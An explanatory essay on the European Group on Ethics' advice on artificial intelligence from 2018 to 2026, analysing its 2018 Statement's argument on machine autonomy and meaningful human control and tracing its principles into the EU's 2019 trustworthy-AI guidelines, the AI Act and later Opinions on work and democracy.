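# The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and its advice on artificial intelligence, 2018–2026

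## The Group and its March 2018 Statement on AI

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent body that advises the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, on the ethics of science and technology. It writes long, numbered Opinions, usually at the Commission's request, and shorter Statements, none of which are binding. The Group's advice on artificial intelligence (AI) begins with the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), and its latest Statements on the subject date from September and November 2026.

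The Commission appointed its first ethics advisers, for biotechnology alone, in November 1991. It replaced them in December 1997 with the EGE, whose remit covers all of science and technology. There were 30 numbered Opinions by 2019 (Frischhut, 2021). In 2018 the Group had a five-year mandate and unpaid members under Decision (EU) 2016/835 (European Commission, 2016). Decision (EU) 2021/156 (European Commission, 2021) removed the mandate's end date, and members have received €450 for a full day's work since Decision (EU) 2024/1997 (European Commission, 2024).

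The Commission President appoints up to 15 people to the Group after an open call and a review of the candidates by a separate committee. The Group reports to the President. It had 15 members in 2018. *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, by the Group's chair, Barbara Prainsack, lists 15 for the 2022–2025 term. In October 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Contact us* page listed 11, three of whom had adopted the 2018 Statement.

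The Group starts work on a request from the Commission or on an idea of its own that the responsible Commission department has accepted. When the Commission makes a request, it sets the scope and a deadline, but the members are free to reach their own conclusions. They hear experts and officials, draft recommendations and look for consensus. If they have to vote, a simple majority decides, and dissenters may attach a minority opinion under their own names. The Group sends the finished Opinion to the Commission President, the European Parliament and the Council, and it is made public immediately. The Group issues Statements when advice is needed sooner than an Opinion could be finished.

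In 2026 the Group is part of an Ethics Advice Mechanism, along with a secretariat inside the Commission and a support project called SAEGE. An office in Bonn coordinates SAEGE, which reviews evidence for the Group and looks for emerging ethical problems. It published its first scan of these problems in October 2026. Under the terms in *Support for the Activities of the European Group on Ethics*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, SAEGE may offer options and conclusions but must leave policy recommendations to the Group.

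### What prompted the Statement

The Group adopted the Statement on 9 March 2018. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, was the sole rapporteur (the member in charge of the text), according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Many people were already writing principles for AI. The European Group on Ethics listed the engineers' association IEEE, the computing society ACM, the 23 Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, a draft declaration from Montreal, the company-led Partnership on AI, and OpenAI. It criticised these efforts as a "patchwork of disparate initiatives", mostly from industry and the professions, with no process through which the wider public could say what it wanted from the technology. Some national governments had passed laws on self-driving cars, while others had done nothing.

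The Group saw two dangers in the patchwork. If rules differ from place to place, developers may move their work to wherever ethical standards are lowest, which the Group called "ethics shopping". And if a few regions, disciplines or companies dominate the debate, it leaves out everyone else's interests. The Group gave no example of a developer that had moved, so the first danger is a prediction, though the pattern is familiar from tax and labour law. The risk of ethics shopping also explains why the Group wanted an internationally recognised framework and not just a European one. Common EU rules would stop shopping between member states, but a company could still leave the Union.

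A more immediate push came from the European Parliament. Its Committee on Legal Affairs, with Mady Delvaux as rapporteur, had drawn up a report on civil law rules for robotics, and the Parliament had called on the Commission to prepare regulation, including an ethical framework for designing, producing and using robots. In its resolution of February 2017, the Parliament also suggested, more contentiously, that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" with a legal duty to make good the damage they cause. The Group did not discuss this proposal by name, but its central argument bears directly on it.

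### The argument from autonomy

The Group set out the argument over about a page. In order, the steps are these:

1. Autonomy is the capacity to legislate for oneself, that is, to think up and choose the norms one lives by and to set one's own goals.
2. No artefact has this capacity, however advanced it is.
3. An artefact therefore cannot have the moral standing of a human person, or human dignity.
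4. Human dignity requires that people can intervene and take part in matters that concern them. It is therefore wrong to manage human beings as one manages objects or data, even where the technology would allow it.
5. Taking and attributing moral responsibility is part of being a person, so nobody can shift responsibility to a machine.

Engineers use 'autonomous' to mean highly automated. The Group thought this use diminished the word's original meaning, so it puts the word in quotation marks whenever it writes about machines.

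The claim that no artefact can be autonomous is the weakest part. The Group observed that self-legislation typically involves self-awareness, self-consciousness and the ability to shape one's own life according to reasons and values, and concluded that only human beings are autonomous. That follows only if no machine could ever have those features, and the Group gave no evidence or argument for this. The claim was reasonable for the systems the Group had in mind in 2018 (call-centre bots, trading software, the chess program AlphaZero), but the phrase "however advanced" extends it to machines that nobody has built yet.

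People don't choose their first norms. They get them from parents, schools and, to some extent, their genes, and we call them autonomous because they can later examine those norms and reject some of them. If that ability is what counts, the fact that an artefact gets its goals from its makers doesn't settle whether it can give itself a law. One could legitimately reserve the word "autonomous" for humans, but no conclusion about how to treat machines would follow from that.

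Nils-Eric Sahlin, who helped adopt the Statement in 2018 and is now a vice-chair of the Group, said at a webinar that ethics advisers should be explicit about their value assumptions. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact* summarised the webinar in November 2026. The 2018 Statement does not meet the standard Sahlin described.

The step from autonomy to moral standing has a different problem. Newborn babies and people with severe dementia do not legislate for themselves, yet nobody in the Group would deny them human dignity. So self-legislation cannot be a requirement for moral standing, and a machine's lack of it does not show that the machine has none. Philosophers who follow Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer base moral standing on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. On their view, a baby and a dog both matter morally because both can suffer,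 so the Group should have considered whether machines can feel anything rather than whether they can legislate for themselves. Machines may still lack moral standing by that test.

The best reply on the Group's behalf draws on its own wording. In its list of principles, the Group described dignity as "the inherent human state of being worthy of respect". Dignity in this sense belongs to every human being from the start, including babies, because humans belong to a kind whose adults normally govern themselves. The Group also denied machines only the standing *of the human person*, which leaves room for a lesser standing, such as the one many people grant to animals.

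This reply accounts for babies, but it makes the argument depend on membership of humankind, whether or not a given individual is autonomous. Singer would ask why species membership should count morally. If the answer is that humans belong to a kind whose mature members govern themselves, then a kind of machine that governed itself would qualify too, and the argument would again depend on the unsupported phrase "however advanced".

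The European Group on Ethics claimed more about responsibility than it needed to. It listed several senses of the word: causing something, having to give an account of it, having to pay for damage, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a social role. It said that responsibility "in whatever sense" cannot pass to a machine. This is plainly too strong for causation, since a faulty sensor can cause a crash. The claim is also doubtful for liability, because the law already makes companies pay damages even though they have no self-awareness. An insured robot with the status of an electronic person could in principle compensate a victim without any inner life.

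There is a good practical argument against that arrangement. A robot would own only what its makers gave it, so they could limit their own losses by giving it little. Blame raises a similar problem. Present systems do not answer for themselves in any way that matters to the person they have harmed, and if people blame the system, no human has to answer either. These reasons rest on facts about existing machines and companies, and would hold even if some future machine turned out to be autonomous.

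The conclusion about managing people depends least on the argument about machine autonomy. If an official settles benefit claims from a spreadsheet and never hears the claimants, the treatment is degrading even though the official is a fully autonomous human being. It is wrong because of what happens to the claimants, so it hardly matters whether a person or a machine decides. The Group's own example was social scoring, in which a state or company rates people on their behaviour. The Group compared such schemes to caste systems because they treat people with different properties as different kinds of people. One can accept this comparison without any view on machine autonomy. The same is true of the claim that people should choose the values their technology serves because they have to live with it.

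The Group's permanent judgement about machines does not hold up. Hardly any practical policy depended on it in 2018, which may be why the Group felt free to assert it in a sentence.

### Meaningful human control

If people are to remain responsible, they need enough control for that to be fair. The Group therefore drew on the principle of "meaningful human control" from the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, citing the campaign organisation Article 36. The Group took the principle to mean that humans, and not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible.

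The word "ultimately" allows for many kinds of control. A soldier who approves each target has control in some sense, as does a commander who releases a weapon for a week, and perhaps an engineer who wrote the software years earlier. The Group recognized this, and wrote that attention now had to turn to what meaningful human control over weapons is and how to institute it. It also asked whether people might end up as "moral crumple zones", placed next to a machine only to absorb the liability when it fails.

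Van den Hoven had a more exact answer, which the Statement does not contain. He and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio published it the same year in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets two conditions. Under *tracking*, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Under *tracing*, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

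The first death of a person in a car driving in 'autonomous' mode, in 2016, which the Group mentioned, shows how the conditions work. Neither the driver nor the software of the car, a Tesla, braked for a lorry trailer crossing the road. Everyone involved in building or using the car had a reason not to hit a trailer, and the car did not respond to that reason in those circumstances, so tracking failed. Tracing is less clear. The driver was formally in charge, but a driver who has watched a car steer itself for hours may neither understand its limits nor be ready to take over. If so, one has to look for the responsible person among those who designed the system and decided how to sell it.

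On this account, having a person at the switch is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A fully automatic system could be under control if it responded to the right reasons and someone who understood it was accountable for it, while a system with an inattentive supervisor might not be. This improves on the Statement because it gives an inspector conditions to check.

The reasons of the manufacturer, the owner and the pedestrian can conflict, and the tracking condition alone does not determine whose should prevail. The tracing condition is hard to apply to learning systems, since the Group wrote that they may do things their designers did not foresee. Taken strictly, it would forbid anyone to deploy a system until some identifiable person understood it well enough to answer for it. That standard would be hard to meet for the technology the Group described, because the Group thought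 its results "impossible" to explain beyond the initial algorithms.

### Why trolley problems are too narrow

Public argument about self-driving cars in those years often took the form of the trolley problem. In the original thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the question is whom the car should be programmed to hit when it cannot avoid hitting somebody.

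The European Group on Ethics objected that framing the ethics of self-driving cars as a choice between two terrible options invites an overly simple calculation of lives lost against lives saved, and overlooks earlier decisions. By the time a car faces such a choice, someone has already decided how fast it may go, what its sensors can detect and where it may drive. The Group wanted to discuss those decisions, the values behind them, and who gets to weigh the values when they conflict. It also questioned the use of surveys that ask people whom they would sacrifice. Such surveys record what people choose in an imagined emergency, which isn't enough to establish what a car ought to do.

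The Group was right that the trolley problem is too narrow a frame, and the 2016 accident supports its view. Nobody in the accident faced a dilemma. The car and the driver failed to brake, and the useful questions concern detection, attention and marketing. But someone must still calculate risks even when there is no dilemma. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to the oncoming traffic, and over millions of journeys its programmers cannot avoid distributing risk between groups of people. The Group's question about who should weigh the values applies to these everyday trade-offs as much as to design.

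### The nine principles

The Group ended its statement with nine "ethical principles and democratic prerequisites", which it based on the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Each comes with several demands. The table gives one of them for each principle (two for privacy).

| Principle | A concrete demand |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Legal limits on making people believe that they are dealing with a human when they are dealing with a machine |
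| Autonomy | People can choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a system |
| Responsibility | Developers and users serve a social and environmental good that democratic deliberation has defined |
| Justice, equity and solidarity | Developers prevent discriminatory bias in data sets, or detect, report and neutralise it as early as possible |
| Democracy | Public debate and engagement decide the key questions of AI regulation |
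| Rule of law and accountability | Governments and international bodies clarify who is liable for damage from 'autonomous' systems |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Strict tests before release, which also cover resistance to hacking and emotional safety |
| Data protection and privacy | No use of data without informed consent; consideration of two new rights, to meaningful human contact and not to be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged |
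| Sustainability | Policies that give priority to protecting the environment |

Some of these principles follow from the argument about autonomy, and others have little to do with it. Under solidarity, for example, the Group worried about insurance. Mutual insurance works partly because nobody knows exactly who will fall ill. If insurers or the healthy members themselves can use detailed data on individuals to see who costs what, they may become less willing to share the risk. This could happen even if a human controlled the machine at every step.

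Under its principle of autonomy, the Group asked for transparent and predictable systems, because users could not otherwise intervene or stop a system when morality required it. This is hard to reconcile with its description, earlier in the same text, of deep learning as often unintelligible to humans. Read literally, the principle would rule out much of the AI that had prompted the Statement. The Group did not say whether it intended this reading or a milder one, in which users need to know enough to recognise when to stop a system but not how it reaches its results.

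The demand for informed consent goes further than EU data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data; others include performing a contract and pursuing a legitimate interest.

The Group did not propose the two new rights, but wrote that "consideration may be given to the ongoing debate" about introducing them. The caution makes sense for the second, a right not to be measured or analysed. If nobody could waive it, a doctor could not use AI on a scan, and medical diagnosis is among the uses the Group mentioned. The right would need exceptions, at least for people who agree to the measurement, and the Group drafted none. A right to meaningful human contact is easier to picture, for instance for an old person whose care home has bought robots, but somebody would have to pay for the contact.

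### What the Group asked of the Commission

The Group asked the Commission to launch and support a broad public deliberation on the ethics of AI. The deliberation was meant to bring the scattered initiatives together, include people with different expertise and values, and lead to a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework. The EU was to take the lead, and the Group offered to take part. It also asked the Commission to investigate which existing legal instruments could deal with the problems it had described, and whether new ones were needed.

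The European Group on Ethics presented the principles in its Statement as a first step towards ethical guidelines that might later serve as a basis for global standards and legislation. It named no regulator, penalties or deadline. Three days after the Statement was adopted, TU Delft called it the cornerstone of AI ethics guidelines that had not yet been written.

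## From the 2018 Statement to the EU's AI guidelines and the AI Act

The European Commission was already planning those guidelines when the Group adopted the Statement on 9 March 2018. That day, a Commission press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2018), announced a new expert group that would propose guidelines on AI ethics, "building on today's statement", and the call for members came out. The published Statement therefore cannot have persuaded the Commission to have guidelines written. But Commission staff had taken part in preparing the Statement, so the officials behind the guidelines may have seen drafts, and the Commission and the Group could each have influenced the other.

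The Commission repeated the promise on 25 April 2018 in its strategy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, but said the guidelines would build on the Group's work and also "take inspiration from other similar efforts". It named the Asilomar principles, the Montreal draft and a list by the trade union federation UNI Global Union in a footnote. The Group had complained of a patchwork of initiatives, and the Commission proposed to draw on several of them.

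The new body, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a representative of the EGE presented the Statement at the experts' first meeting in June 2018. She says it was their first theoretical input and that they built on it throughout. Because Smuha saw the drafting from the inside and had little reason to exaggerate another committee's role, her account is good evidence that the experts knew the Statement, though weaker evidence of what they took from it.

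### From nine principles to four principles and seven requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018. The draft credited the European Group on Ethics with its nine principles and adopted five from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi and colleagues had compared the nine with 36 others from Asilomar, Montreal, the IEEE, the Partnership on AI and a committee of the British House of Lords. They sorted them all under four headings that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had devised for medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both whether people can understand a system and who answers for it.

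So the nine principles reached the guidelines largely through someone else's summary of six sources, one of which was the Statement. Such a summary keeps what the sources share and tends to drop what appears in only one of them.

More than 500 people commented on the draft, and the experts presented the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. They dropped beneficence as a principle and renamed two others, which left respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They also cut the draft's ten practical requirements to seven. They combined eight of the ten in pairs: human oversight with respect for autonomy, robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and non-discrimination with "design for all", meaning access for people of any age or ability. They kept transparency and accountability, and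 added societal and environmental well-being.

| The Group's principle, 2018 | Its nearest place in the 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | One of the fundamental rights behind the four principles, but not a principle or requirement itself |
| Autonomy | Principle of respect for human autonomy; requirement of human agency and oversight |
| Responsibility | Partly the requirement of accountability |
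| Justice, equity and solidarity | Principle of fairness; requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Democracy | Part of the requirement of societal and environmental well-being |
| Rule of law and accountability | The condition that AI be lawful; requirement of accountability |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Principle of prevention of harm; requirement of technical robustness and safety |
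| Data protection and privacy | Requirement of privacy and data governance |
| Sustainability | Requirement of societal and environmental well-being |

Most of the Statement's headings reappear in some form in the guidelines. The main new principle was explicability, since the Group had put transparency under autonomy. The experts also wrote an assessment list, a set of questions developers can use to check a system against each requirement. The Statement had no such list, and Smuha described this practical step as the more important part of the experts' task.

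Most of what the guidelines left out of the 2018 Statement was political. The Statement wanted democratic debate to steer AI, but the guidelines mainly ask developers to avoid damaging democracy. They also leave out the concern about solidarity in health insurance. These omissions follow from the guidelines' focus on developers, who can test a data set for bias but cannot reform social insurance.

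The Group's argument about the word "autonomous" had the least influence. The experts wrote freely of the "autonomy" of AI systems, sorted it into five levels, and asked for more testing as it increases. They also discussed whether machines might one day be conscious and have rights, which the Group had ruled out in a sentence. The experts treated this as an open possibility, though they disagreed about how seriously to take it.

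The final guidelines still directly credit the Group with nine principles, and the experts wrote that they were building on this work. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, traces the guidelines "in particular" to the Group and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

### How the AI Act cites the guidelines

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices. Systems used in sensitive areas such as credit, policing and border control count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, check data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and some other systems, and general-purpose models have separate rules. The Act adds hardly any duties for most other AI. Only the articles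 impose obligations, and the recitals that precede them explain the legislators' reasons.

Recital 7 of the EU AI Act states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. Recital 27 summarises the guidelines' seven requirements, calls them non-binding principles, and states that they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct and, when possible, shape the design of AI models. Both recitals name the High-Level Expert Group but not the EGE.

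The Act cites the guidelines, and the guidelines cite the Statement. These citations document the Group's general influence, but they can't show that a particular article originated with the Group, because the 52 experts could have found the same idea in other lists of principles. Establishing that requires tracing individual provisions.

### Social scoring

In 2018 the European Group on Ethics condemned social scoring as a violation of equality and freedom. It asked how to prevent the use of social scoring as a basis for dominance but did not draft a ban.

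In their draft's passage on citizens' rights, the experts wrote that governments should never score citizens systematically. A few pages later they wrote, more mildly, that general scoring of people's "moral personality" by public authorities endangers freedom, especially when it is disproportionate or has no legitimate purpose. They added that people scored in a limited field, such as school or driving, should get an explanation and ideally a way to opt out. The experts admitted that they had not reached agreement on this part of the draft. By June 2019, in separate policy recommendations, they were advising the EU to ban the use of AI for mass scoring of individuals.

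The Commission included a ban in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, but only for public authorities and those acting on their behalf. Parliament and Council extended it to private companies. Under Article 5(1)(c) as adopted, the ban covers an AI system if:

1. it evaluates or classifies people or groups over a period of time;
2. it does so from their social behaviour, or from known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics; and
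3. the resulting score leads to bad treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

A city would break this rule if it used AI to score residents on their online posts and refused flats to those with low scores, but a bank would probably not break it by refusing a loan to someone who defaulted on their last two loans.

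With its caste comparison, the Group objected to scoring itself, whatever the consequences. Article 5(1)(c) bans scoring only when it leads to unrelated or disproportionate harm, so a government could score everybody without breaching this ban if the scores caused no such harm, although data protection law might still stop it. The legislators' version is easier to defend because the caste comparison doesn't explain why school marks and penalty points on a driving licence, which also classify people, are acceptable.

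But the narrower rule leaves out some uses of AI that campaigners wanted banned. In October 2023, in Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring*, a coalition of groups asked legislators to extend the ban to systems that use a wide range of personal data to flag welfare claimants as fraud risks. The proposals of the time classed most of these systems only as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fraud detection, credit checks and insurance scoring remain outside the prohibition if they serve a legitimate purpose with relevant data and proportionate safeguards. A fraud system that relied on irrelevant data could presumably still fall under it.

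Recital 31 of the EU AI Act justifies the ban on social scoring on grounds of dignity, non-discrimination, equality and justice. This is close to the Group's reasoning in the Statement, but the recital cites neither the Group nor the guidelines, so the link is only a resemblance. The idea for a ban could also have come from China's social credit system, which was much in the news in those years.

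### Knowing that one is dealing with a machine

The Statement was less consistent on this point than its list of principles suggests. In its discussion of bots, the Group only asked whether people have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine. Under the principle of dignity, the Group said there must be legal limits on deceiving people about whether they are dealing with a machine, because human dignity depends partly on our relations with one another, so we need to know when the other party is human.

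The Commission made the same demand in a passage on consumers in its April 2018 strategy, without citing the Group. The experts' draft was stricter. They wrote that a human "always has to know", made developers and deployers responsible for this, and warned that whoever controls a covert system could manipulate people on an unprecedented scale. In recital 27 of the AI Act, the legislators then listed awareness that one is interacting with an AI system as part of the guidelines' principle of transparency.

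Article 50(1) of the Act makes this a duty. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public can use them to report offences.

The Group had asked for more than Article 50(1) provides. It wanted people to keep the right to decide which tasks go to a human and which to a machine. If an automated assistant answers a bank customer's call, Article 50(1) entitles the customer to be told that it is a machine, but not to speak to a person.

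A chain of citations does exist here. The experts had read the Statement, and the legislators took the idea from the guidelines when they wrote recital 27. But the passage on covert systems in the draft guidelines does not credit the Group, so its link to the Statement is only a resemblance, as is the link between the recital and the article.

### Human oversight

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, override it and stop it. These requirements are easier to verify than the Group's principle that humans should "ultimately" remain in control, because an inspector can check whether a stop function works. They are also narrower. The Group wanted meaningful human control to keep people morally responsible,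 but Article 14 leaves open who is to blame when an overseer misses an error.

This link is better documented than the other two. The Group demanded control over 'autonomous' systems under its principle of autonomy, and the experts made human agency and oversight their first requirement. Recital 7 of the AI Act then ties the guidelines to the rules for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 on human oversight. Each text cites the previous one, but only as a whole.

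### Other possible sources

All of this could have happened without the Statement. EU data protection law has restricted decisions made by computers alone since 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation keeps this restriction in Article 22 and gives people a right to human intervention where a contract or consent allows such decisions. This law is an older and more binding source for human oversight than anything the Group wrote. The Commission cited the Regulation's rules on automated decisions in its strategy of April 2018.

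The Parliament's resolution on robotics of February 2017 is an equally plausible alternative source. It called for an ethical framework based on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the same four principles that the experts later took from AI4People. An annex instructed designers to make robots identifiable as robots when they interact with humans. Both ideas were in an official EU text a year before the Statement.

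One way to tell these sources apart is to look for ideas that only the Group held. If the experts or the legislators had adopted the caste argument, or stopped calling machines autonomous, the Statement would be the obvious origin. They did neither, and the Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The Group's ideas that do appear in the guidelines and the Act also had other sources.

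Social scoring is a partial exception. Neither the Parliament's resolution nor the General Data Protection Regulation mentions it, so there are fewer EU texts besides the Statement that could have been the source. But it is also the example with the least documentary evidence of the Statement's influence. A fair guess is that the Group helped to put scoring on the experts' agenda, and that the experts' 2019 advice did more to produce the ban.

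### What the legislators did not take up

The Act contains neither of the two rights that the Group put up for consideration: a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged. The Group was passing on an idea from the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, which had proposed similar rights in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The second right would contradict much of the Act, which sets conditions under which companies and authorities may do these things. For example, a system in one of the listed sensitive areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which implies that profiling is lawful. The Act bans nudging only when manipulative or deceptive techniques distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

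The AI Act also sets no general limit on classifying people by algorithm. Article 5 bans only particular kinds of classification, including social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation. The Group had been especially concerned about people who don't know that a system is classifying them. Article 26 partly addresses this concern by requiring those who use the listed high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people to inform them of that use.

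Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although the Group had discussed autonomous weapons at length. The experts also raised the subject in their draft and supported the Parliament's call of September 2018 for a common, legally binding position. The exclusion had little to do with the Group's advice, because the Treaties leave national security to the member states and the legislators considered international law the better place for rules on lethal force. A system built for an army comes under the Act if a police force later uses it for ordinary policing.

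The Group had most wanted a broad public deliberation, but the public got a six-week online consultation on the experts' draft. The Commission also set up the European AI Alliance, an open forum with over 2,700 members by April 2019. The consultation drew 500 comments, a respectable number for a technical document, but it fell far short of a public debate about which values technology should serve, and the experts had already chosen the principles by then.

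### Influence and legitimacy

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, briefly mentions the Statement as "a promising outline" in a field that had no authoritative overviews yet.

Legal scholars had begun to question the Group's power a decade earlier, when its main subject was biotechnology. Its role then had a firmer legal basis, because Article 7 of the 1998 directive on biotechnological inventions gives it the task of evaluating all ethical aspects of biotechnology. In *Ethical EU Law?* (2008), Busby, Hervey and Mohr examined the Group's influence on legislation. The same year, Aurora Plomer questioned the legitimacy of its role in a Union whose members disagree deeply about matters such as embryo research. The title of Mariachiara Tallacchini's 2009 article, *Governing by Values. EU Ethics: Soft Tool, Hard Effects*, expresses the concern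 that formally non-binding advice can still determine outcomes.

Critics object that appointed ethicists make political choices without a mandate. If the Group advised that health insurers must not base premiums on individual data, for example, healthy people would pay more and sick people less than they otherwise would. Voters and parties argue about such questions, and expertise in moral philosophy doesn't entitle anyone to settle them on their behalf. The usual reply is that the Group only advises. Its advice is public, anyone can criticize it, and elected politicians can ignore it.

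The reply is mostly right about AI. Parliament and Council rewrote the scoring ban, left out the two rights and excluded weapons, and no member of the Group could have stopped them. The reply is less convincing about the stage before a bill exists. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, appoints the Group and often chooses the question. It can then present its own plans as based on independent ethics, as it did the day the Statement came out.

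The charge applies more strongly to the High-Level Expert Group. The Commission picked its 52 members too, some of them from companies that develop or use AI, and legislators wrote the group's principles into the AI Act's recitals.

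## The opinions on work (2018) and democracy (2023)

Nine months after the Statement, the Group published its thirtieth Opinion, on work. The European Commission's *Future of Work, Future of Society* (2018) says that the Commission had asked the Group to examine how work was changing. The Group presented the Opinion to Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, on 19 December 2018, one day after the High-Level Expert Group released its draft guidelines.

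The Group examined AI's impact on jobs, new ways of working in the gig economy, and the use of smart tools and data to recruit and track workers. It called for a "wholescale societal shift" to safeguard justice and solidarity, in the words of a headline in the European Commission's *Future of work* (2018).

Such a shift matters more for some of these problems than for others. A courier whose app sets the pay has a problem with a company's power, and an applicant whom software rejects may have a problem with an unfair decision. Rules about software can help both. They do little for a translator who loses customers to a machine, because this can happen without anyone treating the translator unfairly. The translator needs income, training or another job, which depends on how a society shares the gains and losses from technology. The EU has since legislated on the courier's and the applicant's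 problems, but taxes and social security remain mostly with the member states, so it has much less power to help the translator.

### Platform work and hiring software

The law that covers the courier is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers more than 28 million people who find work through digital platforms, according to the Council announcement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Platform workers*. If certain facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Qualified staff must monitor the platform's automated systems, and workers can contest automated decisions. Platforms also may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or personal beliefs, according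 to WageIndicator's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2024). The Directive came into force on 1 December 2024, and Mondaq, a legal commentary website, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

All this fits the Group's concerns, but the Directive has an older source, the European Pillar of Social Rights, which the EU institutions proclaimed in November 2017. EU-OSHA's *Directive 2024/2831/EU* (2024), a summary by the EU's agency for safety and health at work, links the Directive to the Pillar. The Directive's opening recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), cite the Pillar's tenth principle, on healthy and safe work and the protection of workers' data. The Directive's resemblance to the Group's advice is therefore weak evidence that the Group influenced it.

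The AI Act covers workers outside platforms, such as warehouse staff whose employer uses AI to measure their speed. Its high-risk category includes most AI systems that target job advertisements, filter applications, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, monitor performance, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 57, which does not cite the Group, justifies the high-risk rules by the systems' effect on careers and livelihoods and by the danger of repeating old patterns of discrimination.

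The Group came back to hiring in its Opinion on democracy. *Democracy in the digital age* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that many national laws against discrimination protect only an identifiable victim. If an algorithm shows an advertisement for engineers almost entirely to men, the women who never see it don't know that they have anything to complain about. The AI Act covers part of this gap by requiring the makers of such a system to check their data for bias before anyone complains.

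### Why elections are not enough

The Group adopted the Opinion on democracy, its thirty-third, on 20 June 2023 at the request of the Commission President, Ursula von der Leyen. The Commission was then preparing a Defence of Democracy package against covert foreign influence. The Group looked at that problem but chose a much wider subject.

It rejected a "thin" conception, which reduces democracy to elections, a few other ways to take part, and the rule of law. The *thick conception of democracy* also includes fundamental rights, and values such as justice, equality and solidarity. It requires people to see themselves as belonging to one society and to be willing to support just outcomes for one another. Biller-Andorno and colleagues warned that a state without these elements could become a "phantom democracy", which keeps the outer form of rule by the people but does not protect their interests.

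The argument in the 2023 opinion on democracy starts from majority rule. Following the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, the group held that the purpose of majority rule is to ensure that as few people as possible live under a government they did not elect. If so, majority rule is a means of protecting people's freedom, and a majority that takes away a minority's rights defeats that purpose.

The Group also cited the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, who describe how elected leaders use democratic institutions to destroy democracy, often legally. Between elections, much of public debate takes place on platforms that earn more when outrage keeps people online. A fair election also achieves less if companies have taken over the services that the winner was supposed to run.

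Elections are difficult to protect from foreign interference. International law forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs, but the Group noted that interference in elections usually counts as intervention only if someone changes the result, attacks the voting infrastructure or provokes violent unrest with false news. A government that pays a platform to influence a chosen group of voters in another country might not break any clear rule.

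The evidence on social media is more mixed than the Group's recommendations suggest. In footnotes, the Group mentioned studies that link digital media with more civic participation, and others in which exposure to opposing opinions lowered people's interest in politics. Yet it then stated without qualification that getting news from social media creates echo chambers and isolates people.

### Privacy as room to develop

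People usually think of privacy as a negative right, a right to be left alone. Biller-Andorno and colleagues added a positive right to develop and express oneself without being constantly watched and judged. They took the idea from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who calls privacy the "breathing room" in which people form their own identity.

On the negative view, harm occurs when data fall into the wrong hands. The Group's example was a health insurer that raises someone's premium after learning how much they spend on potato chips. On the positive view, the shopper loses something even if no insurer ever sees the data, because people who expect to be watched change their behavior to suit the observer. This matters for democracy as well as for the individual, because someone who is afraid to look up an unpopular opinion can hardly decide whether it is true.

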